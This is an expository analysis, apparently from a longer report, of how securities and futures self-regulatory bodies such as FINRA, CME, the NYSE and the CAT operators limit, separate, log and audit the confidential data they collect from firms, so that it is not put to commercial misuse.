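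The bond service looks more like regulation than business. FINRA announced the purpose before collecting the data, offered the service to everyone and promised to charge only what it cost, and the SEC must approve the fees. But the court relied heavily on how little data FINRA planned to collect. If FINRA later added the items that customers now buy from private vendors, that reasoning would no longer hold, and the SEC would need to look at competition again.

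Outside approval is also a weaker check than it may sound. Bloomberg, a large company with a business to defend, won only a partial victory in court. It could find just one earlier case, from 1993, in which a court had sent an SEC-approved FINRA or NASD rule back for reconsideration.

### Testing a sample clause

A use limit for a self-regulatory body might read as follows:

> The body may use information it obtains through its supervisory powers, and anything derived from that information, only to supervise firms. It may not use either to set prices, design or sell products, win customers or trade. It may publish totals if nobody can work out from them what any one firm reported. A firm may consent in writing to another specific use, but the body may not reward consent or penalise refusal.

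This wording would block FINRA's bond service unless every underwriter agreed to it. A drafter who wants to allow such services could add an exception for data products that a government agency has approved in advance and that the body sells to everyone at cost. Requiring the agency's approval would keep the body from deciding for itself whether its own product qualifies.

Suppose the body publishes an aggregated market report showing that the three brokers in a small market traded 100,000 contracts in total. The brokers traded 50,000, 35,000 and 15,000. The largest subtracts its own trades and learns that its two rivals traded 50,000 between them. If the smallest has told investors its own figure, the largest can work out the third broker's exactly. If the market had only two brokers, the largest could work out its rival's figure from the total alone. The body therefore has to withhold totals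 for very small groups and check what firms have already disclosed.

Even a report that reveals no firm's figures can do harm. ITG's daily lists of active stocks named no customers, but they could still point fast traders to unmet demand. A similar list might satisfy the sample clause, and might have satisfied the SEC's 2004 test for totals, which depended on whether recipients could identify anyone. The clause should therefore also require a delay long enough for the orders behind the figures to be finished. The body's own commercial staff should get the report at the same time as everyone else, or they could act on it first.

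Suppose an examiner at a self-regulatory body notices in firms' files that many brokers struggle to match their trade records with their clearing firms' records. A year later, he runs a product team at the same body and suggests software to fix the problem. He has copied nothing and may not remember where he got the idea. The words "anything derived from that information" cover the software, but it would be very hard to prove that the idea came from the files and not from a conversation at a conference.

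Some commercial confidentiality agreements have a "residuals" clause, which lets people use whatever they remember without consulting documents. In a self-regulatory body, such a clause would defeat the purpose of limiting data use, since a rival's weaknesses are easy to remember. But banning the use of every remembered idea would make experienced examiners almost unemployable outside supervision. When an examiner's idea might lead to a software product, the body could instead publish the general lesson, without naming firms, before anyone builds the product. Other software companies would then have the same chance to solve the problem, though the examiner would still know which brokers needed the software most. A use limit can't do much about that knowledge, so it is better to keep the examiner away from the product team's work for a time.

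The ban on using regulatory data to set prices needs an exception for fees that pay for supervision. FINRA, for example, charges firms a levy based partly on their gross income, so it has to use their financial reports to work out what they owe. The exception should apply only if the body calculates the fee with a published formula, so that firms can check their bills. If the rate is 0.1% of gross income, a firm with $200 million of income owes $200,000.

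The clause plainly forbids an exchange to use surveillance records to set the volume threshold for a trading rebate, but if it did so, brokers would see only an ordinary discount. To make the ban enforceable, before the body changes a commercial fee it should have to record which data the pricing team used and who took part in the decision. An investigator could then compare that record with the log of who had opened the surveillance files.

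## Separating supervision from the business

A log of who opened the surveillance files helps only if someone is willing to read and act on it. A head of supervision whose budget and bonus depend on the exchange's commercial managers may not want to. A self-regulatory body can reduce this problem by moving supervision further from the business, so that the people who hold regulatory data don't report to those who could profit from it.

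The SEC compared several ways to separate supervision from the business in its 2004 concept release. The table below lists them by degree of separation. It includes contracting supervision out, which the SEC treated mainly as a way to avoid duplicate examinations.

| Structure | Who appoints the supervisor | Who pays | Who can overrule the supervisor, apart from the SEC and the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
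| Separate department | The exchange's board, ideally through independent directors | The exchange | The full board |
| Separate subsidiary | The subsidiary's own board | The exchange's parent company, partly from regulatory fees | The parent company |
| Outside contractor | The exchange, which chooses the contractor | The exchange | The exchange, within the terms of the contract |
| One industry-wide body | A board that usually includes industry members | The supervised firms | That board |
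| Non-industry body | A board that the SEC appoints | Whoever the law says, such as listed companies | Nobody |
| Government agency | The government | The legislature, perhaps from fees on the industry | The legislature |

### Departments and subsidiaries

The New York Stock Exchange strengthened its regulatory department in 2003. It appointed a chief regulatory officer who reported to a committee of independent directors. That committee reviewed the department's plans, budget and staffing every year, and another independent committee set staff pay. The exchange also barred from its board almost anyone with ties to the exchange, its members or its listed companies.

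These changes addressed two forms of the conflict. A commercial manager would find it harder to punish an examiner who refused to share a file, and no director would come from a rival of the firm in the file. The exchange lost expertise as a result, and tried to make up for it with an advisory board of 22 people drawn from its users. The directors had to meet this board at least once a quarter.

The SEC wanted every exchange to have an oversight committee of this kind, but it doubted that committees would remove the conflict. Independent directors would still rely to some extent on industry directors to explain the business, and might have unnoticed biases of their own.

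An oversight committee can also be independent while the board above it is not. Under CFTC guidance, a futures exchange's chief regulatory officer reports to a committee made up entirely of public directors. But FIA (2023), the trade association for the futures industry, pointed out that only 35% of the full board must be public directors. On a board of 20, the other 13 directors could put the exchange's commercial interests first.

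A self-regulatory body can put its supervisors in a subsidiary separate from its business. NASD created such a subsidiary, NASD Regulation, after the SEC found in 1996 that NASD's regulatory staff were not independent enough of Nasdaq's market operations. The SEC expected two subsidiaries with separate boards to divide supervision from the market more clearly than reporting lines inside one company would. The separation should also make improper requests for data easier to notice, because a pricing team that wants a file has to ask another company for it.

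But the two subsidiaries have the same parent. The SEC noted that the supervisors would still belong to a larger competitive business and depend on it for funding. They might also lose touch with how the market worked.

The NYSE adopted this structure in 2006, when it merged with Archipelago and became part of a listed company. It put supervision into NYSE Regulation, a not-for-profit subsidiary with its own board. The subsidiary's parent, however, now had shareholders who expected profits.

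### Hiring an outside supervisor

An exchange can also pay another SRO to supervise for it, under a contract known as a regulatory services agreement. FINRA is the main provider of these services in US securities markets.

In 2007 the part of NYSE Regulation that supervised brokers combined with NASD to form FINRA. In 2010 the NYSE also hired FINRA to monitor trading on its markets, but from 2016 it took much of that work back. An exchange that can end such a contract can regain control of the investigations, and a contractor that wants a renewal has a reason to please the exchange.

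Contracting out supervision keeps examination files away from the exchange's staff, but the exchange needs to know whether the contractor is doing its job well. In futures markets, an exchange that hires an outside body to supervise brokers' finances remains responsible for the result, according to the CFTC's *Conflicts and Affiliations* (2026). The contract should therefore specify what information the contractor reports to the exchange. To check the work, the exchange might need to know that the contractor examined 40 brokers on schedule. It would need the names of any brokers short of capital only if it had to act on the problem, and its commercial staff would never need them.

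Exchanges can also hand over the responsibility itself. SEC rules let SROs with members in common agree which of them will examine each firm, and the others then have no duty to do so. The options exchanges used such an agreement to spare brokers repeated examinations. This also helped confidentiality, because an exchange with no duty to examine a broker has less reason to ask for its records.

### One supervisor for the whole industry

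In what the SEC called the hybrid model, a single SRO supervises brokers while each exchange continues to supervise trading on its own market. The US has moved close to this model since FINRA was formed. The model keeps examinations of brokers away from exchanges that might compete with them, but the exchanges still see the orders. It can also be hard to decide whether the single SRO or the exchanges should enforce a rule. For example, a ban on front running (trading ahead of a customer's order) concerns both how a broker behaves and how a market works.

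The SEC considered letting several SROs compete to supervise brokers. A broker that distrusted its SRO could then move to another. But it could also move to escape an investigation or to find a more lenient supervisor, so the SEC suggested limiting how often brokers could switch.

If one SRO supervised both brokers and markets, exchanges would no longer supervise anyone, and the business conflict would almost disappear. The control conflict could remain, because the largest firms would provide much of the SRO's funding and might also have people on its board. A single SRO would also hold all the industry's regulatory data, so a leak could do more damage. The SEC worried that a body so large and without competitors would be slow to respond to changes in the industry.

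A non-industry body avoids the control conflict too. The SEC's model for such a body was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after self-regulation of auditors had failed. The SEC appoints the board's members. Companies that issue securities pay most of its costs, and they paid $101 million in 2004. The securities SROs had operating expenses of more than $2.4 billion in 2003, though this presumably included the cost of running markets. The SEC questioned whether these companies should also pay for supervising the securities industry.

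Direct government supervision would remove the business and control conflicts, but it would bring back the problems of cost and expertise that led Congress to rely on SROs. The SEC tried to do the detailed work of an SRO itself, in a programme called SECO, and eventually asked Congress to end the programme because the SEC couldn't do the job well. Government supervision doesn't remove the staff conflict either, since an examiner can leave to work for a competitor of a firm whose files he has read.

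### Australia's move to a government supervisor

Australia took supervision of trading away from its main exchange operator, ASX, in 2010. Until then, ASX's rules had been based on a contract with the brokers who used its markets (Mondaq, 2010). A law passed that March gave the securities regulator, ASIC, power to supervise trading and take enforcement action. On 1 August, ASIC took over supervision of the markets and of brokers, including how brokers treated their clients.

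The transfer was closely tied to competition between exchanges. *Market supervision moves to ASIC* (Gibson and Yanco, 2010) reports that the government had approved a rival exchange, Chi-X, in principle, and that ASIC planned to start discussing rules for competing exchanges soon after the transfer. The Trade's *ASIC to take trading venue supervision control from August* reported that many people saw the transfer as a first step towards letting rivals in. If ASX had remained the supervisor, it could have inspected the records of brokers who were deciding whether to send their orders to Chi-X.

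ASIC dealt with the loss of expertise by taking over much of the existing operation. Yanco (2010), its head of market supervision, told brokers that ASIC had based its rules on the exchanges' rules and was using the same systems and many of the same people. According to ASX (2010), 23 of its staff moved to ASIC. This probably made the change easier, but it also meant some of the new government supervisors had recently worked for one of the competing exchanges.

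After the transfer, ASX continued to check whether brokers followed its own operating rules and to supervise listed companies, according to *Asic takes over regulation of exchange trading*. It would therefore still hold some confidential information about brokers that also traded on Chi-X. The transfer reduced what ASX could learn as a supervisor, but ASX could still see the orders that brokers sent to its own market.

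### CME becomes a broker

CME Group, a large operator of US futures exchanges, also runs a clearinghouse, which stands between buyers and sellers and makes sure each gets paid if the other defaults. Most customers trade on its markets through futures brokers, known in US law as futures commission merchants.

CME also supervises many of these brokers. Under a joint plan among the futures SROs, one SRO leads the examination of each broker's finances. CME leads for brokers that belong to its clearinghouse. The National Futures Association (NFA), an SRO to which every futures broker belongs, examines the others. NFA runs no market and has no affiliated broker.

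In August 2022 CME applied to register as a futures broker itself. *Brokers slam CME over 'conflict of interest' in FCM plan* reported that brokers asked how it could be both their quasi-regulator and their direct competitor. CME replied that it had no intention of competing with existing brokers (Basar, 2022, *CME Defends FCM Application*). CME may have been sincere, but it could later change its plans, and it would still have the information brokers had already given it.

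CME already saw brokers' finances and their customers' activity when it examined the brokers. FIA added that clearinghouses often study the likely effects of changing margin, the deposit that covers possible losses, and may collect sensitive data on members' finances and positions for these studies.

FIA also found a gap in the CFTC's rules. One rule bars an SRO's employees from disclosing confidential information that might help someone trade, but it does not stop a clearinghouse employee from sharing a member's information to help the clearinghouse's own business or an affiliated broker's. FIA was unsure whether the rule covered clearinghouses at all. The CFTC's ban on using regulatory data for business or marketing, rule 38.7, applies to exchanges.

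In June 2023, the CFTC asked for public comment on exchanges and clearinghouses with affiliated brokers (CFTC, 2023). One question was how sharing information with an affiliated broker might affect a clearinghouse's ability to get information from its other members, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Requests Comment Regarding Impact of Affiliations on Regulated Entities* (2023).

All six commenters who discussed whether an exchange should be the lead examiner of its own broker, including CME, said it should not. Commenters agreed less about whether it should examine that broker's competitors. NFA warned that access to the competitors' confidential information could make the conflict worse, and that the exchange might appear to supervise them in ways that helped its own broker. Intercontinental Exchange, a rival exchange operator, questioned whether any organisation should audit its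 competitors and asked for at least strong information barriers. Ronald Filler, a law professor, suggested that NFA could examine every broker once an exchange had acquired one.

CME favoured a narrower solution. It supported information barriers and proposed barring people affiliated with a broker from serving on the committee that runs the joint plan or receiving its reports. This would close an important gap, because the lead examiner shares its results with the other SROs to which a broker belongs, so an exchange can learn about a competitor it does not examine. But the proposal would leave the exchange's own examiners in place, and CME cautioned the CFTC against detailed rules.

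In December 2023, CFTC staff issued an advisory on affiliations (CFTC, 2023). In October 2024, NFA approved F&O Financial, a broker that CME owns jointly with another firm. According to Markets Media, FIA said the risks remained unaddressed and called for new rules immediately.

CME asked NFA to examine F&O Financial but continued to examine other brokers that might compete with that firm. This addressed the risk that CME would be too lenient with F&O Financial, but CME still had access to competitors' records.

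By July 2026, when the CFTC proposed new rules, CME was no longer unusual. About eight of the 27 US futures exchanges had affiliated market makers, and about five of the 24 clearinghouses had an affiliated member. Davis Polk's *Vertical integrity* (2026) attributes the proposal to the recent growth of such structures, particularly in prediction markets and digital-asset derivatives.

The CFTC's proposal would bar a self-regulatory organization from being the lead examiner of its own broker and require its supervisory staff to have a separate reporting line. It would also turn existing guidance on boards, oversight committees and disciplinary panels into rules, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Proposes Comprehensive Conflicts of Interest Rules for Vertically Integrated Market Structures* (2026). The comment period ran until early October 2026.

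The most useful part of the proposal for brokers worried about their data would let them choose their lead examiner, subject to certain conditions. A broker that competes with F&O Financial could then choose NFA instead of CME. But this would protect the broker's records only if NFA also stopped sharing the results with CME, or if CME kept them from anyone with a commercial interest. A broker could also switch for the wrong reasons, as the SEC feared in 2004, so the CFTC would need to stop brokers from switching in the middle of an examination.

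### Separation or a ban on common ownership

Some critics think no separation inside a company can be enough. Writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, Slocum argued in *Comments to CFTC On Affiliation* that the CFTC should prohibit exchanges and clearinghouses from operating with affiliates in the markets it oversees. Americans for Financial Reform likewise said that exchanges should be neutral venues and not trade with their own customers.

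The best argument for a ban is that the owner can undo the separation. A chief executive can change reporting lines, move staff or make an exception, and outsiders may not find out. ITG's written policy barred access to customers' orders, but Project Omega saw them anyway. FIA cites the failed crypto exchange FTX, which secretly exempted its trading affiliate, Alameda Research, from the rules for automatically closing out losing positions. This was favouritism rather than misuse of data, but an owner that can secretly make such an exception can presumably also make one to the rules on data access.

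Supporters of separation answer that a ban would also prevent useful arrangements. For example, operators of new markets say an affiliated market maker can help get trading started, and the CFTC thinks affiliated structures may benefit customers. Instead of a ban, the CFTC proposes safeguards such as separate staff, technology and office space, and limits on sharing non-public information. Exchanges have already adopted some of these voluntarily, but the CFTC noted that these voluntary measures vary and that an exchange can weaken or drop them.

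The CFTC doesn't rely on separation in every case. Its proposal would generally bar a futures exchange from having an affiliate that trades on the exchange for its own profit, with a conditional exception for market makers. The conditions include a ban on preferential fees, access or order-matching priority, according to a summary quoted in Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rulemaking on Affiliations* (2026).

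The case for a ban is weaker for examination files than for clearing data. If NFA examined every broker, as Filler suggested, and did not pass the results to CME, CME would lose access to its competitors' examination files without having to sell F&O Financial. But NFA would need more staff who understood the largest brokers, and the industry would have only one financial examiner. FIA already complains that examiners have applied the rules less uniformly as their number has fallen, and that brokers have almost no meaningful way to appeal.

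Clearing data is harder to move to another organisation because a clearinghouse needs to see members' positions to measure its exposure to each member every day and collect enough margin to cover it. If the clearinghouse also owns a broker, the only choices are to keep the information away from that broker's staff or to end the common ownership.

Selling the broker would not end CME's business conflict, however. FIA points out that for-profit exchanges already compete with brokers for clients, data and other services, so CME had some commercial interest in brokers' records even before it owned a broker. NASD could sell Nasdaq and keep supervising because supervision was a large part of its purpose. CME exists mainly to run markets, so it could more easily give up examining brokers than stop competing with them.

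## Limiting what is collected and who can see it

Someone at a self-regulatory body has to see the regulatory data, no matter how its departments are arranged. Limits on how the data is used and separation between departments both depend on the people with access behaving well, and relying on this becomes riskier as more people have access.

The more people who can see a broker's records, the more likely it is that someone will misuse them. Suppose each person with access has a 0.5% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is about 5% with ten people and about 50% with 140, roughly the number who had access at ITG. The 0.5% is invented, but the same pattern holds for any small risk. A leak is also harder to trace when 140 people could have been responsible.

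A self-regulatory body can collect less data, remove identifying details, keep the data in one controlled place, grant access by task, log every query and place restrictions on people who leave. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the central record of US orders and trades, shows how extensive these controls can be when competing exchanges share one database.

### What the CAT holds

Before the CAT, regulators had to reconstruct market activity from separate sources, which was slow and prone to error. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the agency told the exchanges and FINRA in 2012 to plan a single record. It approved their plan in 2016, and they reported in July 2024 that the system was complete.

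Brokers and exchanges report each order when it begins, and again whenever someone routes, changes, cancels or executes it. FINRA CAT, the company that runs the system, links these reports into one history. For example, a broker might send an order for 10,000 shares to one exchange, get 2,000 of them, cancel the rest and try a second exchange. The CAT would show all of this, but without it the second exchange would see only the order for 8,000 shares.

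The 2016 CAT plan projected 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day, more than ten times the projection. The SEC had expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million.

The exchanges that can query this record compete with one another for orders. Nasdaq and Cboe each have six exchanges in the plan, NYSE has five, MIAX has four, and several others are independent. Under the SEC's Rule 613, the exchanges must agree to use the data only for surveillance and regulation. Every individual with access must make a similar promise.

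The rule has one exception, which lets an exchange make commercial use of data it reported itself, if other laws allow this. The exchange already has that data, so a ban would achieve little. The CAT is dangerous mainly because it shows what brokers do elsewhere. An exchange that wanted to offer rebates to brokers who use a rival, as in the earlier example, could use the CAT to identify those brokers.

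### Collecting less

The surest way for a self-regulatory body to protect firms' confidential data is not to collect it, because the body can't leak or misuse data it doesn't hold. For each item it collects, the body can ask which supervisory task would fail without that item and whether it could request the item later instead.

The CAT's owners and the SEC have applied something like this test to investors' personal details. The original plan required the CAT to collect social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In 2020 the SEC allowed the exchanges to collect only names, addresses and birth years instead. In February 2025 it let them stop collecting those too for anyone with a US social security or taxpayer number. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), issued in January, extended this exemption to foreigners and companies,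 and required the CAT's operator to delete the details it had already stored.

In 2012, the SEC thought that having customers' details on hand would help regulators identify suspects quickly. By 2025, it was more worried about sophisticated hackers and had concluded that regulators could get a customer's name efficiently enough by asking the broker.

For conflicts of interest, the more important advantage of asking the broker is that someone outside the organisation knows about the request and can complain if it looks odd. An employee who looks up a name in a database may leave a trace only inside his own organisation.

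A body can also hold less data by keeping it for a shorter time. Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) describes a further amendment, approved in March 2026 to save money. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) lists shorter retention among the cost savings, with less processing and fewer reports. Deleting old data also protects it. A three-year-old order is useless to someone who wants to trade ahead of it, though three years of orders would still reveal a good deal about a broker's habits.

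The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is now safer for investors because it collects less information about them, but this can leave regulators relying on a less secure system. When regulators need a customer's name, they often use "electronic blue sheets", a system from the late 1980s through which brokers answer requests about completed trades. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, told the SEC that one response could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of social security numbers in plain text, and that it knew of no rule requiring regulators to encrypt the stored numbers.

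### Removing identities

The CAT still needs to tell customers apart, because a trader who manipulates a share's price might place orders through three brokers, and each broker's records could look normal on their own.

The CAT identifies each customer by a code created in two steps. The broker first converts the customer's social security number into another value and sends only that value to a separate part of the CAT. That part converts it again into the final code, which the broker never learns. The same person gets the same code at every broker, so regulators can follow a customer's trading without knowing who the customer is. If regulators need the name, they ask a broker that reported the customer's orders.

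SIFMA, which represents brokers, said its members questioned the need for the customer database once it no longer held customers' names. The Financial Information Forum suggested creating the customer codes elsewhere and closing the database. The NYSE replied that exchanges couldn't supervise trading effectively without the codes, and that removing them would mean more blue sheet requests and higher costs for everyone. According to the SEC, the exchanges as a group called the ability to follow one customer across markets a critical innovation of the CAT. They left open the possibility of closing the database later if they found another way to produce the codes.

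Replacing customers' names with codes does not hide their trading patterns, which can reveal who they are. Suppose a fund announces that it bought three million shares of a small company in May, and only one code in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) shows purchases of that size. Anyone who can search the database can then identify the fund's code and look up all its other trades. Large investors are the easiest to identify this way, and they are also the customers competitors would most like to know about.

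Removing customers' names does not hide the brokers. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has to record which broker reported each order so that regulators know whom to ask about it. An exchange's pricing team would learn as much about brokers' routing from the CAT today as before 2020.

The dispute over personal data is therefore weak evidence about conflicts of interest. The American Securities Association, another trade group, argued that collecting investors' personal details violated the constitutional right to privacy. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, defended the CAT's security in January 2025 but agreed that it should stop collecting personal information on retail investors. The exchanges then proposed the change themselves. They could give up this information with little harm to their supervision, and they expected to save about $12 million. Routing records are much harder to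 give up, because the CAT's main purpose is to follow orders between markets.

### Keeping the data in one workspace

Once a user downloads a file, the database's controls no longer protect it. The user can copy it, email it or leave it on a shared drive that the pricing team can open. A self-regulatory body can prevent much of this by making analysts run their queries inside one controlled system and requiring a second person to approve anything they take out.

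The CAT does not seem to work entirely like this. In 2026 the SEC asked whether the plan should impose more requirements on how users store and track data after downloading it. The CAT's security chief already checks whether each exchange's security policies are "comparable" to the CAT's. If they aren't, and the exchange doesn't fix the problem promptly, he must tell the committee that runs the CAT on behalf of the exchanges and FINRA, which means an exchange with weak controls is accountable first to other users of the CAT.

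The SEC has generally been confident about the CAT's security, which it described as stringent in August 2020, but it is now considering stricter measures, including "zero trust" systems. These assume an attacker may already be inside the network, so they check every request for data, even one from an employee at their usual desk. They suit a body with a conflict of interest because it often needs to guard against employees who have valid passwords.

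Using a single workspace has its own risks. An intruder may reach everything in it, and the SEC asked whether some variety in exchanges' security policies might protect the data better. People are also more likely to work around a workspace that is slow or awkward. For regulatory data, the best arrangement is probably a single workspace with separate compartments, so that an examiner assigned to one broker can't open another broker's files.

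### Granting access by task

The CAT's plan requires exchanges to grant access by role and to use information barriers to keep out unauthorised staff. These rules should exclude the pricing team. They restrict regulatory staff less, because the plan lets those staff use the data for economic and market-structure analyses as well as for surveillance, investigations and examinations. A study of why orders are moving from one exchange to another could count as market-structure analysis, and the exchange's commercial managers would be very interested in the findings.

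Access granted by task is narrower than access granted by role. An examiner might have to state which case he is working on, and the system would then show him only the firms and dates that the case covers. His access would end when the case did. The SEC has asked what standards a user should have to meet before seeing CAT data, and whether those standards should differ between its own staff and the exchanges' staff.

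Surveillance is harder to restrict because undetected manipulation could be in any broker's orders, so a computer has to scan them all. But people don't have to see everything the computer scans. If it flags 30 suspicious orders out of a billion, an analyst can start with those 30 and request more data as needed.

Removing tools can also narrow access. The March 2026 amendment closed the CAT's Online Targeted Query Tool, which few people used. Katten's *The CAT's New Diet* puts the saving at $2.5–3.5 million a year. But the tool's former users may see more data than before if they now run much broader searches with the remaining tools.

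### The committees behind the shared price feeds

Restricting access is most awkward when the people who run a shared service also work for its competitors. US exchanges jointly run the public data feeds that report share prices and trades from every market, and some of them also sell their own feeds. The committee for the public feed covering Nasdaq-listed shares could include people responsible for both kinds of feed. Nasdaq also operated that public feed and managed its contracts, so its staff had the feed's customer list, which would have been valuable to anyone selling a competing product.

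The exchanges already published some information about these conflicts voluntarily, and in 2019 they proposed making this compulsory. The SEC thought the proposal too weak. Its May 2020 order, published in the Federal Register (2020), required each exchange to list its own data products, link to their prices, and explain whether selling them affected its representative's pay. Auditors, lawyers and other contractors with access to sensitive information also had to disclose their ties before starting work. People had to disclose a conflict if a "reasonable objective observer" might doubt their impartiality, even if they felt unbiased.

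Several commenters said that disclosure wasn't enough. An exchange could publish its conflict and then vote to keep the public feed worse or more expensive than its own. The SEC therefore added three restrictions:

- An exchange may not appoint a representative who works on its own data products if his pay depends directly on that business and a reasonable observer would expect this to affect his judgement.
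- A member that hasn't filed an adequate disclosure can't take part until it does.
- A member may not vote on a contract that it or an affiliate is seeking, or on how well either of them has performed one.

The minutes must record every recusal. A recused member may not vote but may still join the discussion, although some commenters had asked for a ban on both. An exchange bidding for a contract could learn a lot from hearing the other members discuss rival bids.

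A companion order, also in the Federal Register (2020), dealt with who could see what. It divided confidential information into three classes.

| Class | Examples | Who may see it, apart from SEC staff |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Customers' finances, audits of customers, personal details | The companies that run and administer the feed; the committee only in limited circumstances |
| Highly confidential | Contract negotiations, personnel matters, intellectual property | The committee in closed session, or its legal subcommittee |
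| Confidential | Papers that the committee or one of its members has marked as confidential | The committee and its advisers; others who need it for their work on the feed |

The exchanges wanted to let their representatives share confidential and highly confidential information with colleagues when they reasonably thought they needed to do so for their employer. The committee's advisers objected that this assumed the representatives were there to serve the exchanges rather than the public feed. The SEC agreed and removed the representatives' discretion. It let the committee authorise them to share confidential information only when this served the feed.

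The SEC also required the policy to classify information by its content. Under the exchanges' draft, anything said in a closed session would have become highly confidential, so the committee could have kept an ordinary decision secret by discussing it in a closed session.

The safeguards were weakest for the most sensitive class, Restricted information. It stayed with the companies that ran and administered the feed, and Nasdaq did both jobs. The brokerage Charles Schwab wanted the administrator's staff kept apart from any exchange's data business. On the same day as the two orders, the SEC told the exchanges to propose a new plan with an independent administrator, which would address the problem more directly.

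Penalties were uneven too. The committee could remove an adviser who leaked highly confidential information, but the suggested remedy for a leak by an exchange's representative was a letter of complaint to the SEC. One commenter wanted the same treatment for both. The SEC refused to allow an exchange's removal from the committee, because the law makes exchanges responsible for running the feed. Any body whose members have a legal right to take part will face this difficulty, which is a good reason to limit what they see.

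### Nasdaq's objections

Nasdaq objected when the SEC moved to carry these policies into the new plan. Conley (2020), its corporate secretary, complained that the SEC had rewritten the exchanges' proposals without first publishing its own wording for comment. As a result, she argued, the confidentiality policy contained serious mistakes. Its literal wording stopped the administrator from giving customers' details to a lawyer trying to collect their unpaid bills, or to an accountant auditing the feed's finances.

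Conley also argued that the policy cut representatives off from their managers. The law holds the exchange and its directors responsible for following the plan, but a representative might not be allowed to tell them what was happening or get advice from the exchange's lawyers. The SEC's staff were sympathetic to the concern about lawyers and auditors but had no power to change the text.

The objection about lawyers and auditors seems right, and the policy could easily meet it by naming them as permitted recipients and binding them to the same rules. The objection about managers is harder to meet because a senior manager at Nasdaq is responsible both for complying with the plan and for the business that competes with the public feed. One solution would be to let representatives report to a compliance officer with no commercial duties, who could tell the board about a problem without passing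 on customers' names.

Conley also noticed that the rule on pay covers only voting representatives, and she could find nothing to stop an exchange's other employees from attending meetings. A body that copies the rule should apply it to everyone who attends.

### Logging every query

A log should record who ran a query, when, for which case, which firms and dates it covered, and how much data it returned. Misuse shows up in the last three items. Suppose an examiner is investigating one broker's trades over three days in March, but his query returns six months of routing records for 40 brokers. His access and case number were valid, but the query was far too broad for the task.

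The CAT's plan already requires logging and monitoring. The SEC has asked whether it should go further, perhaps by using AI to spot misuse, and how to stop a user from targeting someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". It also asked whether to publish the number of users and their reasons for using the data. A broker can't inspect the log, because the entries would reveal who was under investigation. But a published count might show, for instance, that one exchange ran five times as many queries as another of similar size.

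The people whose activity is logged, including the database's administrators, must not have access to the log. The body's audits should check it. Because no log records conversations, logging works best when few people have access to the data.

### When people leave

The usual protection when staff leave is a cooling-off period, a set time during which someone who has seen a firm's confidential data may not work for that firm's competitors.

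The right length for a cooling-off period depends on how long the data stays useful. Suppose a body plans to inspect 30 of its 200 brokers next year, and an examiner who knows the list leaves in October to join one of them. With a six-month cooling-off period, he would start work in April, when most of the inspections might still be ahead. His new employer could tidy up the files it expected the body to check. To prevent this, the body could extend the period until the inspections were over or draw up a new list when he left.

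Changing the information in this way is often cheaper than restricting the person. Keeping an examiner who earns $150,000 a year on full pay for six months would cost $75,000, whereas drawing up a new inspection list might take a few days' work. But a body can't change everything the examiner knows, such as which firms have poor controls, so a fixed period of restriction will be too long for some information and too short for the rest.

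A cooling-off period also doesn't help if a former examiner has friends who still work at the body, because he could ask one of them for the new list. Limiting access by task makes this harder, because most of his former colleagues could not open the list, and the log would show who had. The body should also end an employee's access as soon as he accepts another job, and check what he opened or downloaded in the preceding months.

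Cooling-off periods are least practical for people on loan from the industry. Few firms would lend an expert to a committee for six months if that person then could not return to work for another six. The self-regulatory body has to limit what these people see during the loan instead. For instance, it could let them help write a rule using anonymised examples but keep them away from any file about a competitor of their employer.

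## Detecting misuse and holding the body to account

Strict access rules make misuse less likely, but someone still has to notice and prove any that occurs. The firm that loses business is badly placed to do either. Suppose an exchange's affiliated broker wins three of a rival's largest clients in a month, soon after the exchange examined the rival. The affiliate can say that it offered a better price, or that the clients were already unhappy. The rival can't check whether the affiliate saw its file, because the exchange holds the record of who opened it.

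A lawsuit might force the exchange to produce that record, but the rival first needs a case that a court will hear. In a market manipulation suit, for example, the plaintiff must set out as far as possible what the defendant did, when, and with what effect on the market. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, stated this requirement in *City of Providence v. Bats Global Markets, Inc.* (2017). The rival in this example knows the effect but not what the defendant did or when.

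### Matching queries to business decisions

The body's query log is the obvious place to look for misuse, but queries will often come shortly before business decisions by chance. Suppose surveillance staff open brokers' routing records on one working day in five, at random. The chance that they do so at least once in any five working days is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Even at an exchange that never misused the data, about two-thirds of price changes would therefore come within five working days after a query.

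The names in the log are more revealing than the dates. Suppose the exchange has 200 brokers and a new rebate benefits ten of them. In the month before, one employee looked up 12 brokers, including eight of those ten. If the employee had chosen brokers at random, the expected overlap would be 0.6 brokers (12 × 10 ÷ 200). Eight is far too many for coincidence, but there could be an innocent reason, since large brokers attract more surveillance and qualify for more rebates. An investigator should therefore check how often the employee looked up other brokers of the same size.

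An outside auditor should make these comparisons and choose which decisions to examine, because the body could leave out embarrassing ones. The auditor could also plant a false record in the data, such as an invented client whose phone number the auditor controls. If a salesperson calls that number, someone has leaked the client list, even if the log looks normal. This detects only misuse that involves contacting someone, and the surveillance staff's software has to ignore the false record.

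Logs don't record conversations, so the body also needs people to report misuse. A member of the pricing team may be the only person who knows where a list of brokers came from. He needs protection from dismissal and a way to report what he knows to someone who doesn't answer to his managers. NYMEX's slow response to the complaint about its leaks suggests that complaints should go to someone outside the body who can open the log and must reply by a deadline. If a firm complains, the auditor could at least confirm that every search of the firm's records had a proper purpose.

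### What the SEC can do to an exchange

The SEC can inspect an exchange without proof of misuse. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* also authorises it to censure an SRO, limit its activities, suspend its registration for up to a year, or revoke it. The SEC can also remove an officer or director who wilfully broke the rules or abused their authority. Revocation is hardly a credible threat against an organisation as large as FINRA or the NYSE, because the market would need a replacement immediately.

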